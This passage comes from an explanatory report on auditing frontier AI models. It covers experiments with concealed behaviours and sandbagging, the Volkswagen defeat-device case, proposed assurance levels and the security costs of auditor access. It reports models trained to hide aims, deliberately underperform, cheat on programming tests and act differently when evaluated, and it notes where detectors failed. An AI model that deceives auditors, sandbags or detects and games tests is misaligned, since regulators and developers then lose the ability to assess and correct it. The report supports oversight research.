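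With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator named the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent and needed only black-box access. It used a second AI model to write a range of unfinished texts, which the audited model continued. Tools that read or altered the activations did worse than the best tool. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models reported faults they did not have and the investigator investigated those instead.

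The result suggests that deeper access is not always better, but it partly reflects the investigator's limits. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one white-box tool detected internal activity related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The OCC similarly failed to follow up on JPMorgan's breach reports. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may get more out of the same tools, and the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is already well behind the best models.

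The best black-box tools in these experiments also require more access than a customer normally has. An ordinary chat window does not let users remove the conversation format and have the model continue raw text, so an auditor may need the company's cooperation even for black-box testing.

How a model had learned a behaviour affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. When the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. On those models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat the chat interface by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a frontier model with a concealed aim would resemble.

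Auditors may also need to find out whether a model is sandbagging, or hiding what it can do. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with partners. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in some tests. Another team had 160 hours of work to identify the sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompting and detectors that read the models' activations. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly.

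Internal access gave the auditors one useful clue, but it was not enough for them to succeed. The activation detectors correctly flagged a sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the team could not tell which results to trust.

Training on a single correct example of a test answer was enough to bring the sandbagging models up to full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was less useful for identifying which models were sandbagging. This may be good enough for judging risk, since a regulator mostly needs to know what a model can do, not whether it was hiding it. However, the auditor needs the right to train the model, which a company is much less likely to grant than the right to ask it questions.

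Taylor and colleagues tested only ten models with one team of auditors, and they built some of the models to deceive. A model that came to hide its abilities without its developers intending it might be easier to catch, particularly if it wrote out its reasoning about hiding them.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators have already encountered products that behave differently under examination. US regulators tested car emissions on rollers in a laboratory, using speed patterns that every manufacturer knew. According to the notice of violation that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in September 2015, software in the company's diesel cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect tests. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between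 10 and 40 times the legal level.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by fitting cars with portable equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a repair that did little. The EPA and California's Air Resources Board then said they would not certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it could explain the readings. Volkswagen admitted what the software did, and later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

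The road test was a black-box test, since the researchers measured exhaust gas without reading any software. It succeeded because the cars' software could not distinguish the test from ordinary driving, but it showed only that something was wrong. The explanation came when regulators threatened to withhold a certificate the company needed to sell cars. The power to withhold that certificate is a control right like the one the FAA held over Boeing.

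Taylor and colleagues note that frontier AI models can already behave differently under evaluation. An AI auditor could copy the road test by making its questions look like ordinary use, although a model may be better than a car at detecting a test. Regulators would also have less reason to expect an admission, because Volkswagen's engineers had written the software and could explain it, whereas an AI developer might not understand the results any better than the regulator does.

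### Four levels of assurance

An audit report can easily mislead readers if it leaves out how deeply the auditors looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. Each level sets out the access an auditor has and the conclusions it can support.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss | Rough cost |
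|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, word probabilities, some internal documents | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
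| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

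The main divide is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, auditors can catch carelessness and honest mistakes but assume the company is not actively deceiving them. A laboratory test of a Volkswagen would have given roughly level 1 assurance about its emissions. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest governments might need level 4 to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, since neither would trust the other's claims.

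In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, they thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. The deals that METR and others have since made with Anthropic and OpenAI go some way towards level 2, despite the dispute over what evaluators may publish. The earlier investigation at OpenAI does not fit the scale neatly. The researchers had unredacted transcripts, which is more than level 1 includes, but could not make the queries required at every level. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would probably fall between levels 2 and 3, depending on how freely they could choose what to examine.

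The cost estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain, look low for the upper levels. At $500,000 per person a year, $5 million pays for ten people, but level 4 calls for several independent teams with no shared dependencies. Ten people would have to be very well equipped to cover every model, data centre and major decision at a large developer. Level 3 also requires funding from outside the audited company, a change that Gujarat's experiment made for factories.

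Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from a bigger market for audits. But the scale may also restrain that market, because a company will find it harder to advertise a report as a full endorsement if the auditor has to declare that it is only level 1. At present a company loses very little by refusing an auditor access. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

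### The security cost of looking inside

Deeper access gives more people the chance to copy valuable information, such as a model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and that there are probably more cases that aren't public. Queries also carry risks. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used them to work out hidden features of a model, extract its training data or train an imitation.

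Casper and colleagues think companies can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level they already accept from their own staff. Auditors can run white-box tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, though the interface needs careful design because an expert could reconstruct the weights from some of the model's internal calculations. Auditors can also develop tests on a mock version of the model, and the company then runs those tests on the real one. For unrestricted access, auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do in nuclear plants. Contracts and professional penalties would deter leaks.

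Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival developers regularly try to hire them. That is a fair point about any single auditor, but an auditing organisation that works for several developers might collect secrets from all of them, which would make it a more attractive target for spies than one company's staff.

Goyal and colleagues' results suggest a less burdensome protection. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the reply and used a random formula to compress them from several thousand numbers into 256. Their lie detectors still scored 0.98 using this summary from just one layer. A company might therefore be able to hand over a scrambled summary of one layer's activations and withhold everything else, although somebody would first have to test how much it reveals.

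Auditors' work also has to be protected from the company, which is why the European Commission can require a company to switch off logging of its evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that hide the auditors' questions from the company and the model from the auditors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for this on specialised secure hardware, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

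A company could also keep the whole examination in-house. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors who report directly to the board and can in principle see everything. This exposes fewer secrets but makes it harder to show that the auditors are independent. Boeing's authorized representatives had the same weakness, and no rule required them to tell the FAA about a worrying simulator result. An internal auditor at an AI developer would help a regulator only if the law required the company to share the auditor's findings.
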